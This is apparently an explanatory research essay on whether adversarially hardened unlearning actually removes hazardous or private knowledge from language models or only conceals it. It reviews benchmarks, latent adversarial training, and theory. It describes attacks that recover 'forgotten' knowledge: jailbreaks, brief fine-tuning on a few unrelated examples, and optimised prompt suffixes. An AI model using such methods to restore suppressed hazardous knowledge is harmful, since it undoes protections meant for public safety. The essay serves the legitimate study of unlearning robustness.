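# Does Adversarial Hardening of Unlearning Remove Knowledge or Conceal It?

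## What it would mean to remove knowledge from a language model

Machine unlearning is further training meant to make a language model lose chosen knowledge while keeping the rest. There are legal and safety reasons to want this. Article 17 of the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, gives people a right to demand the erasure of their personal data. Authors and newspapers have sued over copyrighted text in training data. Developers also worry that models trained on much of the public web have learned facts that would help someone build a weapon. A developer could remove the offending documents and train again from scratch, but that costs far too much to repeat for every request. Unlearning is cheaper because the developer keeps the finished model and adjusts its weights, the billions of numbers that training produced.

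Researchers have repeatedly extracted supposedly forgotten facts from unlearned models. One response is adversarial hardening, which trains the model during unlearning to resist a simulated attacker that tries to elicit the knowledge. The attacker may then fail because the knowledge is gone, or because the model has learned to resist that kind of attack. Telling these apart requires a precise definition of removal, but for some years researchers called both outcomes "unlearning".

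### How unlearning works

The developer starts with two collections of text, a forget set containing what the model should lose and a retain set on which it should stay unchanged. *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Łucki, Wei and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a forget set of research on enhanced pandemic pathogens and a retain set of general biology. Most methods then combine a training goal for each set, and differ mainly in how they worsen the model's performance on the forget set.

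Gradient difference raises the model's prediction error on the forget set while lowering it on the retain set. It minimises −L(forget) + L(retain), where L is the ordinary training loss (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024, *TOFU*). *Negative Preference Optimization* (2024) introduced NPO as a drop-in fix for the instability caused by raising error without limit. NPO treats each forget-set answer as a bad example and makes it less probable than it was in the original model. RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning) changes the hidden states, the vectors a model computes for each token at a given layer. It pushes them toward a fixed random vector on forget-set text and keeps them near their old values on retain-set text.

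*SoK*, a survey by Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025), sorts unlearning methods by intention. It classifies gradient difference and NPO as attempts to remove knowledge, and RMU as an attempt to suppress it. But the survey argues that the removal methods mostly end up suppressing knowledge too. One piece of evidence is that an unlearned model often fails a harmless question when it appears next to a forget-set question. If the knowledge were simply gone, the added question should do little damage. Forget-set material in the prompt seems instead to trigger failure.

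### What the standard tests measure

TOFU, from Maini and colleagues, is one of three benchmarks that recur in this literature. It consists of 200 invented authors, with 20 questions and answers about each. Because the authors are invented, the model's earlier training data contains no facts about them. The experimenter fine-tunes the model on all 200, then tries to remove what it learned about 2, 10 or 20 of them. The remaining authors form the retain set. To score the result, the experimenter computes how probable the model makes several wrong answers to each question relative to the right one, then checks whether the distribution of these ratios matches that of a model fine-tuned only on the retain set.

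MUSE (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2024) uses real text: BBC news articles from after August 2023 and the Harry Potter books. It scores unlearning on six criteria, three that matter to the data's owner and three that matter to the company running the model. The owner wants a model that does not reproduce the text, cannot answer questions about it, and does not reveal that it was in the training data. The company wants the model to keep its general ability, and wants the unlearning method to handle large forget sets and successive removal requests.

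WMDP is the most important test for hazardous knowledge. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, built it from four-option questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, so blind guessing scores 25%. Experts wrote the questions as proxies, covering precursors to dangerous knowledge and topics close to it, so that publishing the test would not give anyone dangerous instructions. The version that Łucki and colleagues used has 1,273 questions on biology and 1,987 on cybersecurity. In their 2024 measurements, RMU lowered the biology score of Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter model, from 64.4% to 29.9%, while its score on a broad exam covering 57 tasks fell only from 58.1% to 57.1%.

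In TOFU and MUSE experiments, researchers deliberately teach the model the target material, so the forget set is known exactly. Models learn the knowledge that WMDP tests during pretraining, from documents nobody can list in full. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, argue that lowering a WMDP score is therefore not unlearning. They would reserve the word for a guarantee that the updated model is approximately indistinguishable from one retrained without a precisely specified forget set. They also point out that a retrained model will still get some forget-set questions partly right from general knowledge, so a test that rewards only failure perversely favors a model that refuses everything over one that never saw the data.

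### Outputs, hidden states and weights

A score of 29.9% describes the model's outputs. Knowledge can be absent there and present further in.

*Do LLMs Really Forget?* (Reisizadeh, Ruan et al., 2026) gives an example from the MUSE news articles. According to Elton John, Paul O'Grady hosted a stag party for John and David Furnish in 2005. After unlearning with NPO, the model answers 2004 when asked for the year. But a probe, a small model trained to read information from another model's hidden states, still gets 2005 from layer 28 of the unlearned model.

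They also prove that such a split is possible in principle. The last step of a language model multiplies the final hidden state by a matrix, which gives every token in the vocabulary a score, and then turns the scores into probabilities. The probabilities depend only on the differences between scores. If moving the hidden state in some direction adds the same amount to every score, the probabilities do not change, and anything the model encodes along that direction is invisible in the output. Their bound on the leak at the output is ε² times the variance of the encoded signal, where ε measures how unevenly the direction moves the scores. If ε is zero, the output leaks nothing, but the hidden state can still contain an arbitrarily large amount of information, depending on the earlier layers. The theorem rests on simplifying assumptions about noise and shows only that this split can happen.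 Probes are needed to test whether real methods produce it.

A hidden state exists only for a particular input, so finding no knowledge in one doesn't show that the model has lost it. Suppose the early layers respond to a hazardous topic by filling the state with noise. The later layers may still store the facts, but they receive noise and pass on noise, so a probe on that prompt finds nothing. Łucki and colleagues describe RMU in roughly these terms, and one of their attacks searches for prompt openings that keep the noise from starting. The weights therefore have to count as a third place to look for knowledge, separate from the hidden states. Li and colleagues had read near-chance probe scores as a sign that RMU, their own method, did more than mask the information. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, object that probes read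 hidden states rather than weights. They point out that probes fail on RMU models even though jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's training) can still extract the knowledge.

### A definition at the level of the weights

Deeb and Roger require that the knowledge be gone from the weights, and they illustrate this with a question that has two plausible answers, whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948, which is correct, or 1949. If every document had given 1949 instead, the same training and unlearning would have produced another set of weights. If the unlearning removed the fact, the two sets may differ because training involves randomness, but not in any way that depends on the year.

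In symbols, let Y be the answer, θ the weights after training and U the unlearning procedure. The procedure fully removes the information if and only if

I(U(θ); Y) = 0,

where I stands for mutual information, the amount by which seeing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Suppose a fair coin decides which history takes place, and an examiner who did not see the coin receives the final weights. Before looking, the examiner is at fifty-fifty, which is one bit of uncertainty. If the weights settle the year, the mutual information is one bit. If they only allow the examiner to be 75% sure, the uncertainty falls to about 0.81 bits, so the mutual information is about 0.19. Removal means that the examiner can study every weight with every tool and still be at fifty-fifty.

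This standard is appealing because it covers attacks nobody has invented yet. Processing the weights cannot create information about Y that they lack, so if the mutual information is zero, no attack can extract any. The standard also catches a failure that looks like success in accuracy scores. Suppose a model reliably answers 1949 because unlearning pushed it away from the true year, 1948. Had the true year been 1949, it would reliably answer 1948, so an examiner can recover the year by reversing the model's answer. A score far below 25% on a four-option test is therefore a warning sign that the model retains the knowledge.

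Deeb and Roger restrict their definition to facts that are practically impossible to guess from other knowledge. A model that can still report that an organisation turned fifty in 1998 can work out the founding year, so it has not lost that fact. Yoon and colleagues' standard concerns the removal of training data, whereas Deeb and Roger's concerns the removal of the fact itself. A model retrained without one document can meet Yoon and colleagues' standard perfectly and still hold the founding year in full in its weights if other documents repeat it. The two standards will often agree for personal records. For hazardous knowledge, what matters is whether the fact is gone, and *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) still takes near-zero mutual information as the ideal.

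Removal means that the weights no longer contain the target information, so no method can extract it from them. Concealment means that the weights still contain it but some ways of eliciting it fail. Ordinary refusal training is a shallow form of concealment.

Nobody can compute the mutual information for a real model, since that would take many full training runs, each on data from a different invented history. Researchers instead attack the model and check which facts they can recover. Recovering facts that the attack could not have supplied itself shows that the weights held them, but a failed attack is inconclusive, because the facts may be gone or the attack may be weak.

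### What deeper concealment would look like

Adversarial hardening makes this asymmetry worse. A hardened model is trained to resist one family of attacks, called its attack class, so the failure of those attacks is weak evidence that the knowledge is gone. A more informative test uses an attack outside that class and checks how much of the knowledge the attack itself teaches the model.

In a hypothetical example, the original model scores 65% on a four-option test and the hardened model scores 27%. An attack of the kind used in training raises the hardened model's score to 28%, while a different method, such as fine-tuning on related questions, raises it to 58%. The gap closed, meaning the share of the lost accuracy that an attack restores, is about 3% for the first attack and 82% for the second. The same fine-tuning brings a comparable model that never learned the facts to 32%. The 26-point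 difference between the two fine-tuned models must come from the hardened model's weights. This pattern is deeper concealment, in which the kind of attack used in training fails but another method recovers more than a model that never learned the material could supply.

The 58% would prove little without the comparison to the never-trained model, because strong attacks can put knowledge into a model. Ren and colleagues report work on attacks that tune the numbers fed into the model in place of ordinary words, and these attacks can make a model produce text it has never seen. If the never-trained model also reached 58%, the score could be explained by the attack alone. If every attack on the hardened model stalled near 32%, the result would fit removal and as-yet-unbroken concealment equally well.

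Unlearning may remove only part of the knowledge, so the question is usually how much hardening removed, and which facts. A forget set of a thousand independent facts, each with two equally likely values, holds a thousand bits, and unlearning might erase three hundred of them and leave seven hundred in place. A single accuracy figure cannot distinguish this from a partial weakening of all the facts. A score of 50% on four-option questions could mean that the model knows a third of the facts and guesses on the rest, or that it slightly favors the right answer on most questions. Removal may also depend on how the model learned the facts. In Deeb and Roger's tests, facts from pretraining came back almost entirely, whereas random birthdays that they had taught the model by fine-tuning came back far less after unlearning with gradient difference.

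### Who needs removal

Whether knowledge is removed or only concealed matters most when a developer publishes a model's weights. Anyone can then fine-tune the model, edit its hidden states or keep trying new attacks for years, and the developer cannot recall the file. Łucki and colleagues therefore conclude that, for safety purposes, unlearning has failed if even one method recovers significant accuracy without adding the knowledge itself. Li and colleagues conceded in 2024 that their method, RMU, did not prevent relearning in open models. They argued mainly for using it in closed models, where a company can unlearn hazardous facts before it lets customers query or fine-tune the model. That argument is weaker if the facts are only concealed, because a customer with fine-tuning access could recover them using training data that looks harmless. Łucki and colleagues did this to a model unlearned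 with RMU, using ten unrelated examples.

Unlearning can also compromise privacy if it goes too far. Lee and colleagues imagine a diagnostic model that has unlearned a patient's record. If an outsider can work out that the record was once in the training data, that alone links the patient to the disease. The outsider can infer this when the model assigns the record an abnormally low probability, lower than it would assign a record it was never trained on, because this indicates that somebody wanted the record removed.

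Surveys disagree about how thoroughly different kinds of knowledge must be removed. Ren and colleagues suggest that data protection law may demand strong guarantees of removal, while controlling outputs may be enough for harmful knowledge. In *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026) nearly reverse this. They rank defences in three levels: suppressing behaviour, weakening the internal representation, and true forgetting, which they define as equivalence to a retrained model. They hold that suppression is enough for copyrighted text, that personal data needs the middle level, and that hazardous knowledge needs true forgetting, which none of the methods they reviewed achieves. Much of the disagreement seems to be about the attacker, since Ren and colleagues are considering expected conditions of use, while Shankar and colleagues are considering a determined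 adversary who may have the weights.

It is reasonable to argue that safety does not require removal. Deeb and Roger list as a limitation that removal is a stronger property than safety strictly needs, since making information hard enough to reach could be sufficient. Ren and colleagues go further and say that suppression can take priority over true removal where it meets the practical need. Most security works this way, by making access difficult enough rather than impossible. Deeb and Roger caution, however, that resistance to jailbreaks is difficult to measure and that developers have tended to overestimate it, so information may seem hard enough to reach only because the attacks tried were weak.

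A fairer test of "hard enough" would compare the effort of recovering the knowledge with the effort of finding the material and teaching it to a model that never had it. No form of unlearning can stop an attacker from doing the latter. If recovery takes as much effort, removing the knowledge would have protected nobody any better than concealing it. But if a little fine-tuning on unrelated data brings the knowledge back, the attacker gets facts from the model without having to find them.

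## How a simulated attacker is built into unlearning

Hardening borrows from adversarial training, which researchers developed to protect image classifiers against inputs altered to cause mistakes. In each round, an attack routine searches for the alteration that most increases the current model's error, and a training step then adjusts the weights so that the model still answers correctly.

In unlearning, the developer wants the model to fail on the forget set, so the attacker tries to make it succeed. Ordinary unlearning looks for weights θ that minimise F(θ) + λR(θ). Here F measures how readily the model still produces the forget-set material, R measures its error on the retain set, and λ sets the balance between them. Hardening replaces F with its worst value under attack:

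min over θ of [ max over a ∈ A of F(θ, a) + λR(θ) ]

A is the attack class and a is one attack from it. The attacker chooses a to reach the inner maximum, and the developer trains the model to reach the outer minimum. The objective covers only attacks in A, so the result depends heavily on which part of the model the attacker may change, and by how much.

The prompt is an obvious thing for the simulated attacker to alter, because most real attackers can change nothing else. But a prompt is a string of discrete tokens, and the number of possible strings is enormous. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, compared the computation needed for a related problem, training a chat model to refuse harmful requests. R2D2, a method that searches for hostile prompts during training, needed about 6,500 times as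 much computation as ordinary refusal training. A method that altered the model's internal numbers needed nine times as much as ordinary training. Those numbers vary continuously, so the attack routine can calculate which way to move them.

Yuan, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust Knowledge Unlearning*, justify the shortcut by noting that any hostile prompt takes effect by changing hidden states, so a developer can train against those changes directly instead of searching for prompts. But the simulated changes only loosely match those that prompts can cause. Many hidden states correspond to no possible prompt, and some prompts may move a hidden state further than the simulated attacker's limit allows.

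### Latent adversarial training, step by step

Latent adversarial training (LAT) trains a model against altered hidden states. Casper and colleagues (2025) used it in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* to protect models against failures for which the developer has no examples. Their attacker is untargeted, meaning it pushes the model away from the desired output without aiming at any particular bad one. Sheshadri and colleagues (*Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, 2025) gave the attacker a target, which in unlearning is the forget-set text. In their refusal experiments, untargeted training gave similar protection to targeted training against some jailbreaks and much worse protection against others, which suggests that the target matters.

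The method treats the model as two functions in sequence. The function f turns text into hidden states at a chosen layer, and g turns those hidden states into a probability for each possible next token. Without an attacker, the output is g(f(text)).

In the inner step, the weights stay fixed. The attack routine takes a text from the forget set, adds a change δ to its hidden states, and searches for the change that makes the text's actual tokens as likely as possible:

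δ* = the δ with ‖δ‖₂ ≤ ε that minimises −Σⱼ log P(tⱼ | g(f(t₁…tⱼ₋₁) + δ))

Here tⱼ is the j-th token of the text, ‖δ‖₂ is the length of the change and ε is the limit on that length. The sum is the ordinary training loss, so the attacker changes hidden states to reduce the same loss that pretraining reduced by changing weights. The attacker searches for δ with projected gradient descent, which repeatedly moves δ a short way in the direction that reduces the loss fastest, then shrinks it back to length ε if it has grown too long.

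In the outer step, δ* stays fixed and the weights change. For the method that Sheshadri and colleagues call gradient ascent (GA), the weights move to minimise

−Σⱼ log(1 − P(tⱼ | g(f(t₁…tⱼ₋₁) + δ*))) − Σₖ log P(rₖ | g(f(r₁…rₖ₋₁)))

The first sum falls as the model assigns lower probability to the forget-set tokens, even with the attacker's change applied. The second is the ordinary loss on retain-set text r, computed without the attacker's change. The routine then takes new texts and searches for new attacker changes to the updated model.

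An attacker helps by keeping the training signal from fading. Under this loss, the downward push on a token's score equals the token's current probability. If ordinary unlearning has cut the probability of a revealing word to 0.02, the push is also only 0.02, and training has nearly stopped, even if a slightly different hidden state would still produce the word. If the attacker finds a δ that raises the probability to 0.60, the push becomes thirty times as strong, and training starts to suppress the word under that δ.

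Without the limit ε on the change, the attacker could supply the text itself, and the developer would be training against that text rather than against anything in the weights. But if ε is close to zero, LAT is just ordinary unlearning. No theory gives the right value, and Sheshadri and colleagues chose theirs by trying a range.

### Where the attacker acts

The developer also has to choose which layers to attack. Sheshadri and colleagues typically got better results by attacking several layers at once, each with its own limit, and settled on four evenly spaced layers as a rule of thumb. For RMU, they got the best results by attacking the layer just before the one whose hidden states RMU pushes toward a random vector. When they attacked one layer earlier, they had to lower the limit, or the model failed to unlearn at all.

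Yuan and colleagues varied which single layer they attacked in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an 8-billion-parameter chat model. Attacks near the input helped unlearning most. As the attack moved deeper, the results approached those of ordinary unlearning, presumably because a late change has few layers left to affect. Attacking the embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens before the first layer, did not help.

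Forgetting improved when the attacker searched for a few steps, then got worse with more. It improved even when the attacker did no search and only added a small random change. Some of LAT's benefit may therefore come from training on noisy hidden states, whether or not the noise is adversarial. The evidence is thin because both comparisons used one unlearned model.

### Adding the attacker to RMU

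GA and LAT fit together neatly, because the attacker raises the same token probabilities that the training lowers. In RMU the two sides have different goals. The training minimises

(1/L) Σₜ ‖h(t) + δ* − c·u‖² + α·(1/L) Σₜ ‖h(t) − h₀(t)‖²

where the first sum runs over forget-set tokens and the second over retain-set tokens. L is the number of tokens, h(t) is the hidden state in the model being trained, and h₀(t) is the hidden state in the original. The fixed random vector is u, while c sets its length and α sets how much weight the retain set gets. The attacker still searches for changes that make forget-set text likely. The training, however, only tries to bring the disturbed hidden state back to the random vector. RMU with LAT is therefore a min-max game only in a loose sense, since the training never directly lowers the quantity that the attacker raises.

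RMU also trains very little of the network. Sheshadri and colleagues followed the original recipe and updated weights in three neighbouring layers. All other weights stayed the same, so however well this version of LAT scores, it can remove at most what those layers held.

### Results on hazardous knowledge

Sheshadri and colleagues tested both combinations on Zephyr-7B. The forget sets were the biology and cybersecurity texts that accompany WMDP, and the retain set was WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They trained each version with three random seeds and averaged the scores over 1,000 questions per subject. The original model scored 62.5% on biology and 43.2% on cybersecurity.

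They then tried to restore the knowledge through relearning, by fine-tuning each unlearned model repeatedly on two randomly chosen forget-set texts, and recorded its best score at three checkpoints. LAT's attacker had changed only hidden states, so fine-tuning is a kind of attack that LAT did not train against. The scores below are percentages, and the last two columns are calculated from the other columns and the original model's scores.

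| Subject | Method | After unlearning | After relearning | Points regained | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | GA | 37.4 | 63.0 | 25.6 | 102% |
| Biology | GA-LAT | 26.9 | 55.4 | 28.5 | 80% |
| Biology | RMU | 31.9 | 50.3 | 18.4 | 60% |
| Biology | RMU-LAT | 25.0 | 43.0 | 18.0 | 48% |
| Cybersecurity | GA | 30.1 | 42.2 | 12.1 | 92% |
| Cybersecurity | GA-LAT | 29.6 | 40.0 | 10.4 | 76% |
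| Cybersecurity | RMU | 28.4 | 35.0 | 6.6 | 45% |
| Cybersecurity | RMU-LAT | 24.4 | 31.0 | 6.6 | 35% |

LAT lowered every score, both before and after relearning. On average, Sheshadri and colleagues report, relearning closed 74.7% of the gap without LAT and 59.9% with it. LAT did little harm to general ability. On MMLU, the 57-task general exam, the original model scored 59.9%. Adding LAT to RMU lowered the score from 59.2% to 58.0%, while adding it to GA raised the score from 48.0% to 56.6%.

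### What the numbers suggest about removal

Whether hardening made GA more resistant to relearning on biology depends on the statistic. Plain GA lowered the model's score from 62.5 to 37.4, a loss of 25.1 points, and relearning raised it to 63.0, a gain of 25.6. The gap closed is 25.6 / 25.1, or 102%. GA-LAT lowered the score from 62.5 to 26.9, a loss of 35.6 points, and relearning raised it to 55.4, a gain of 28.5, or 80% of the loss. The hardened model therefore resisted relearning better by gap closed, even though it regained more points.

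The points regained show how much knowledge was merely concealed. A rise of 28.5 points means that the hardened model answered 285 more of 1,000 questions correctly. It could hardly have learned that many answers from two texts, so most of that knowledge must have been in its weights all along. The larger gain does not make GA-LAT worse than GA, because GA-LAT started from a lower score and had more to regain. Plain GA had lost only about 25 points and regained them all. The difference of 2.9 points is also well within the noise of three runs.

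Gap closed has the opposite bias. It divides the points relearning restores by the points unlearning removed, so a method that lowers scores more gets a better result even if relearning restores just as much. Averaged over the four comparisons, relearning restored 15.7 points without LAT and 15.9 with it, so LAT's smaller average percentage comes entirely from its larger initial loss, 26.4 points against 20.9.

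The shortfall that remains after relearning is the best candidate for removed knowledge. On biology, plain GA has no shortfall, while GA-LAT has one of 62.5 − 55.4 = 7.1 points, a fifth of what the model lost in unlearning. The shortfall was also larger with LAT in the other three comparisons, so the results are compatible with LAT removing a little more than the method it was added to. But 7.1 points is closer to an upper bound on removal than an estimate, because the attack was brief and used very little data, and a longer one might have recovered the rest. The final scores of GA and GA-LAT also differ by slightly less than two standard errors, so it is uncertain whether LAT gave any advantage.

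Sheshadri and colleagues had hoped that LAT would remove the neural circuitry behind unwanted behaviour. They write that their results "support but do not yet confirm" this, and they left the study of mechanisms to later work. They also note that models easily relearned what had been removed, whichever method was used. The results seem to support removal only weakly, since better concealment would produce the same pattern.

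### Tests with prompts

Hardened models do better on prompts, another test outside LAT's attack class. Sheshadri and colleagues made Llama-2-7B-chat unlearn the Harry Potter books by training it toward versions of the text with generic details in place of the distinctive ones, and away from the original text. GPT-4 then rated how much the model's continuations showed knowledge of the books, from 0 to 1. On plain prompts, the original model scored 0.533, the unlearned model 0.042, and the model unlearned with LAT 0.027.

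They repeated the test in Spanish, with a jailbreak, and with a summary or the opening lines of the first book in the prompt. LAT lowered the score in every case, most of all with the summary, from 0.116 to 0.039. It also lowered the MMLU score from 45.6% to 43.9%. They did not try relearning on these models, so the results concern only what prompts can elicit.

Yuan and colleagues used a harder test, a suffix optimised to bring back forgotten answers. Their hardening method, latent adversarial unlearning, has the same inner and outer steps as LAT. They applied it to NPO and trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to forget real-world subjects such as a famous author. They scored each answer by how much of the correct wording it contained. On the forgotten subjects, the original model scored 76.9%, NPO reduced this to 40.3%, and the hardened version of NPO reduced it to 15.5%. Scores on closely related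 questions also fell, from 87.6% originally to 75.1% after NPO and 63.3% after hardening.

Yuan and colleagues ran the suffix attack on ten models, each of which had unlearned a different subject. The suffixes raised the score by up to 15 points with ordinary NPO, and by roughly half as much with the hardened models. The hardened models also started lower, so their advantage is clearer here than on WMDP. But this is a less demanding test of removal, because the hidden-state attacker was designed as a stand-in for hostile prompts, and training against it had prepared the models for something close to the test. The suffixes still recovered some of the knowledge from the hardened models.

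An attacker who lacks the unlearned model can tune the suffix on the original model instead. Against ordinary NPO, this worked almost as well as tuning on the unlearned model, which suggests that the two models still responded to prompts in much the same way. Against the hardened models, it achieved little. Hardening had apparently closed many of the routes these suffixes exploited, though suffixes tuned on the hardened model could still exploit others.

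### Other attack classes

Several later methods keep LAT's two steps but change the details of the hidden-state attack. *AGT^AO* (2026) introduces the attack gradually because unlearning already tends to destabilise a model. Tian and Zhou (2026), in *A Robust Unlearning Method with Adaptive Knowledge Guidance and Memory Preservation*, attack only the attention heads that matter most for producing forget-set text. Attention heads are the components that carry information between token positions.

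Other methods let the attacker change something else altogether. Fan, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks*, start from the fact that fine-tuning changes weights, and give the simulated attacker the same power:

min over θ of [ max over ‖δ‖₂ ≤ ρ of F(θ + δ) + λR(θ) ]

Here δ is a change to the weights and ρ limits its length. Finding the worst such change exactly would be expensive, but for a small ρ it is approximately a single step of length ρ in the direction in which F rises fastest. Substituting that step into the objective turns the attacked term into approximately

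F(θ) + ρ‖∇F(θ)‖₂

where ∇F(θ) is the slope of F with respect to the weights. The training therefore makes the model produce less forget-set material and also flattens the surroundings, so that small changes to the weights do little to bring the material back. Machine-learning researchers already knew this technique as sharpness-aware minimisation and used it to help models perform well on new data. It covers fine-tuning only as far as the approximation holds, and a determined attacker can move the weights much further than ρ.

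TAR trains the model against simulated fine-tuning runs of more than one step. Reisizadeh and colleagues propose PARS, in which the attacker trains decoders to read the forgotten answers from hidden states at several layers.

| Attack class | What the simulated attacker may change | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Optimized prompts | The tokens of the input | R2D2, which Sheshadri and colleagues compared with LAT in refusal training |
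| Weight perturbations | The weights, within a small fixed distance | Sharpness-aware unlearning (Fan and colleagues) |
| Simulated fine-tuning | The weights, through a number of training steps on chosen data | TAR |
| Probes | Nothing in the model itself, only the decoders that read its hidden states | PARS (Reisizadeh and colleagues) |

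## Why resisting a fixed set of attacks does not require removal

Hardening trains a model to reduce the attacker's success at eliciting forget-set material, and that measure does not depend on why an attack fails. If one model has lost a fact and another stores it but blocks every attack in the class, the strongest attack does equally badly against both. The forget term of the loss is then the same for both models, so it does not push training toward removing the fact. The retain term may even be lower for the model that stores the fact, if deleting it would disturb related knowledge that should stay.

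Training can therefore achieve a low loss by removing the knowledge, concealing it, or any mixture of the two. The result depends on which change training reaches first, and a small example shows that the attacker can affect this.

### A constructed example

This hypothetical example is far simpler than any language model. Every question has a yes-or-no answer, and the two answers are equally common. The early layers turn the question into a hidden state with two coordinates. The first, r₁, serves other tasks, and the second, r₂, encodes the answer as +1 for yes and −1 for no. The output layer gives "yes" a score (a logit) of +r₂ and "no" a score of −r₂. The right answer therefore scores 2 higher than the wrong one, so its probability is 1/(1 + e⁻²), or 88%.

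The simulated attacker works as in LAT. It is given the right answer and can change the hidden state by a vector of length at most 2 to make that answer likely, so its best attack is to push r₂ two units toward the right answer. The table shows the results for several versions of the model.

| Version of the model | Probability of right answer, no attack | Probability under the best attack | Answers a probe can read |
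|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 88% | 99.8% | 100% |
| Output layer's weight on r₂ is zero | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| r₂ is always 0, output layer as before | 50% | 98% | 50% (guessing) |
| Both changes | 50% | 50% | 50% (guessing) |
| r₂ has the opposite sign and triple the size | 0.2% | 12% | 100% |

When the output weight is zero, no change to the hidden state, however large, affects the model's answer. But anyone who inspects r₂ can still read every answer from its sign.

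Erasing r₂ does much worse under attack. The hidden state no longer contains the answer, but the output layer still responds to r₂, so the attacker can write the answer in. This raises the loss as if unlearning had failed, even though the attacker supplied the answer. If the output weight is already zero, also erasing r₂ does not change the loss. The reversed version has the lowest loss, because the LAT loss keeps falling as the probability of the right answer drops below 50%, and the attacker cannot push r₂ back past zero. A probe can still read every answer from the reversed version by flipping the sign.

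Gradient descent, starting from the original model, heads for the zero output weight. Let a be the strength with which the early layers write the answer into r₂, and w the output layer's weight on it. Both start at 1. Under the best attack, the forget loss is

log(1 + e^(2w(a + 2)))

and without an attacker it is log(1 + e^(2wa)). In the version without an attacker, the loss presses equally hard on a and w, and they shrink toward zero together. With the attacker, the pressure on w is proportional to a + 2 and the pressure on a is proportional to w, so at the start w feels three times as much. If training takes very small steps with the same learning rate for both, (a + 2)² − w² stays at its initial value of 8. When w reaches zero, a is therefore still √8 − 2, or about 0.83. There the pressure on a vanishes, and w stays put because a negative weight would give the attacker a new opening. The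 attacker has left more of the answer in the hidden state than ordinary unlearning would have.

The example has only one attacked layer, followed by a linear output. A real output layer serves every topic, so it cannot simply drop a direction that the retain set also uses. The later layers would have to learn to ignore the answer only on forget-set text, which takes nonlinear processing. The example also puts all the knowledge before the attacked layer, where the forget loss has no further effect once the later layers stop responding. Language models store facts in later layers too, and deleting those facts is one way to make the attack fail. The warning therefore applies mainly to facts that the model retrieves before the attacker intervenes.

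### A theorem about directions the output layer ignores

Reisizadeh and colleagues prove a general version of the zero-weight case. Let C be the context (the prompt and the answer so far), S the meaning of the right answer, R the final hidden state and Z the token the model produces. The output layer computes the scores WR + b. They call a direction v of length 1 ε-insensitive if

min over λ of maxᵢ |(Wv)ᵢ − λ| ≤ ε

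Moving the hidden state one unit along v changes every token's score by the same amount λ, to within ε. In the constructed example, ε for the r₂ direction is 1 in the original model and 0 once the output weight is zero.

They then split the hidden state into parts:

R = r₀ + (μ_S + ζ)v + ξ

Here r₀ is the average hidden state, μ_S is the average displacement along v when the answer is S, ζ is the fluctuation around that average, and ξ is everything at right angles to v. The theorem assumes that ζ follows a normal distribution with variance τ², and that ζ and ξ are independent of both the context and the answer. It then gives two bounds:

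I(S; R) ≥ ½ log(1 + N(μ_S)/τ²)

I(S; Z | C) ≤ ε² Var(μ_S)

N is the entropy power, a measure of how spread out a continuous quantity is. The upper bound follows from comparing two answers, s and s′. Switching between them moves the hidden state along v by μ_s − μ_s′. The common shift λ cancels, leaving a difference of at most ε|μ_s − μ_s′| in any score. Reisizadeh and colleagues show that such small differences can separate the two output distributions only slightly. They then average over all pairs of answers. For the lower bound, they use only the hidden state's position along v, which is a signal plus normally distributed noise. The gap between the bounds can be wide because ε depends on the output layer and μ_S on the layers before it.

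### What the comparison establishes

The two bounds measure different things. The upper bound is conditional on the context. A factual question usually has one right answer, so the context already determines S and the output can't reveal anything more about it. I(S; Z | C) is then zero for every model, including the original one that answers perfectly, so a value of zero doesn't show that a model suppresses anything.

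The lower bound has the opposite problem, because a hidden state can contain full information about an answer the model never learned. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) prove in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that different prompts almost surely produce different final hidden states in standard transformer language models. They found no exceptions in billions of comparisons on six models. The hidden state therefore identifies the question, and if the question determines the answer, I(S; R) is as large as it can be even in a model that never learned the fact. Someone with unlimited resources could work out the question from the hidden state and look up the answer elsewhere. The gap that the theorem describes would therefore appear both in a model that answers perfectly and in one that never saw the material.

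The output side is easy to repair, because the same proof works without the conditioning and gives I(S; Z) ≤ ε² Var(μ_S), a bound that is large only for a model whose outputs vary with the right answer. The hidden-state side needs a narrower notion of information. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) proposes counting only what a chosen class of predictors can extract, which equals ordinary mutual information when the class has no limits. For instance, an encrypted message has high mutual information with the plans it describes but is useless to someone who cannot decrypt it. Processing never creates information in the ordinary sense, but as *Data Checklist* (2024) points out, it can make existing information more usable. Usable information is closer to what knowing a fact means. A model that knows when an organisation began turns the question into a hidden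 state from which a simple probe can read the year, while the hidden state of a model that does not know contains little more than the question.

Two of the theorem's assumptions also fit language models badly. If the answer is a year, a name or an option letter, μ_S is discrete, so its entropy power is zero and the lower bound reduces to I(S; R) ≥ 0. The conclusion can still hold in such cases. If r₂ in the constructed example had normal noise with a standard deviation of 0.5, its sign would be right 97.7% of the time, which gives at least 0.84 bits of information out of a possible one, regardless of the output layer.

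The noise assumption is harder to justify. An ordinary language model computes R from C without randomness, so the context and the answer together determine ζ. ζ can then be independent of them only if it is constant, which contradicts the assumption that it is normally distributed. Strictly, the theorem describes a model with random noise added to its hidden states.

### An adversary at chance

Researchers working on fair classifiers met the same problem years earlier. To stop a classifier from using a person's race, gender or age, they trained it against an adversary that tried to predict the attribute from the classifier's hidden state. The training seemed to have succeeded when the adversary did no better than chance.

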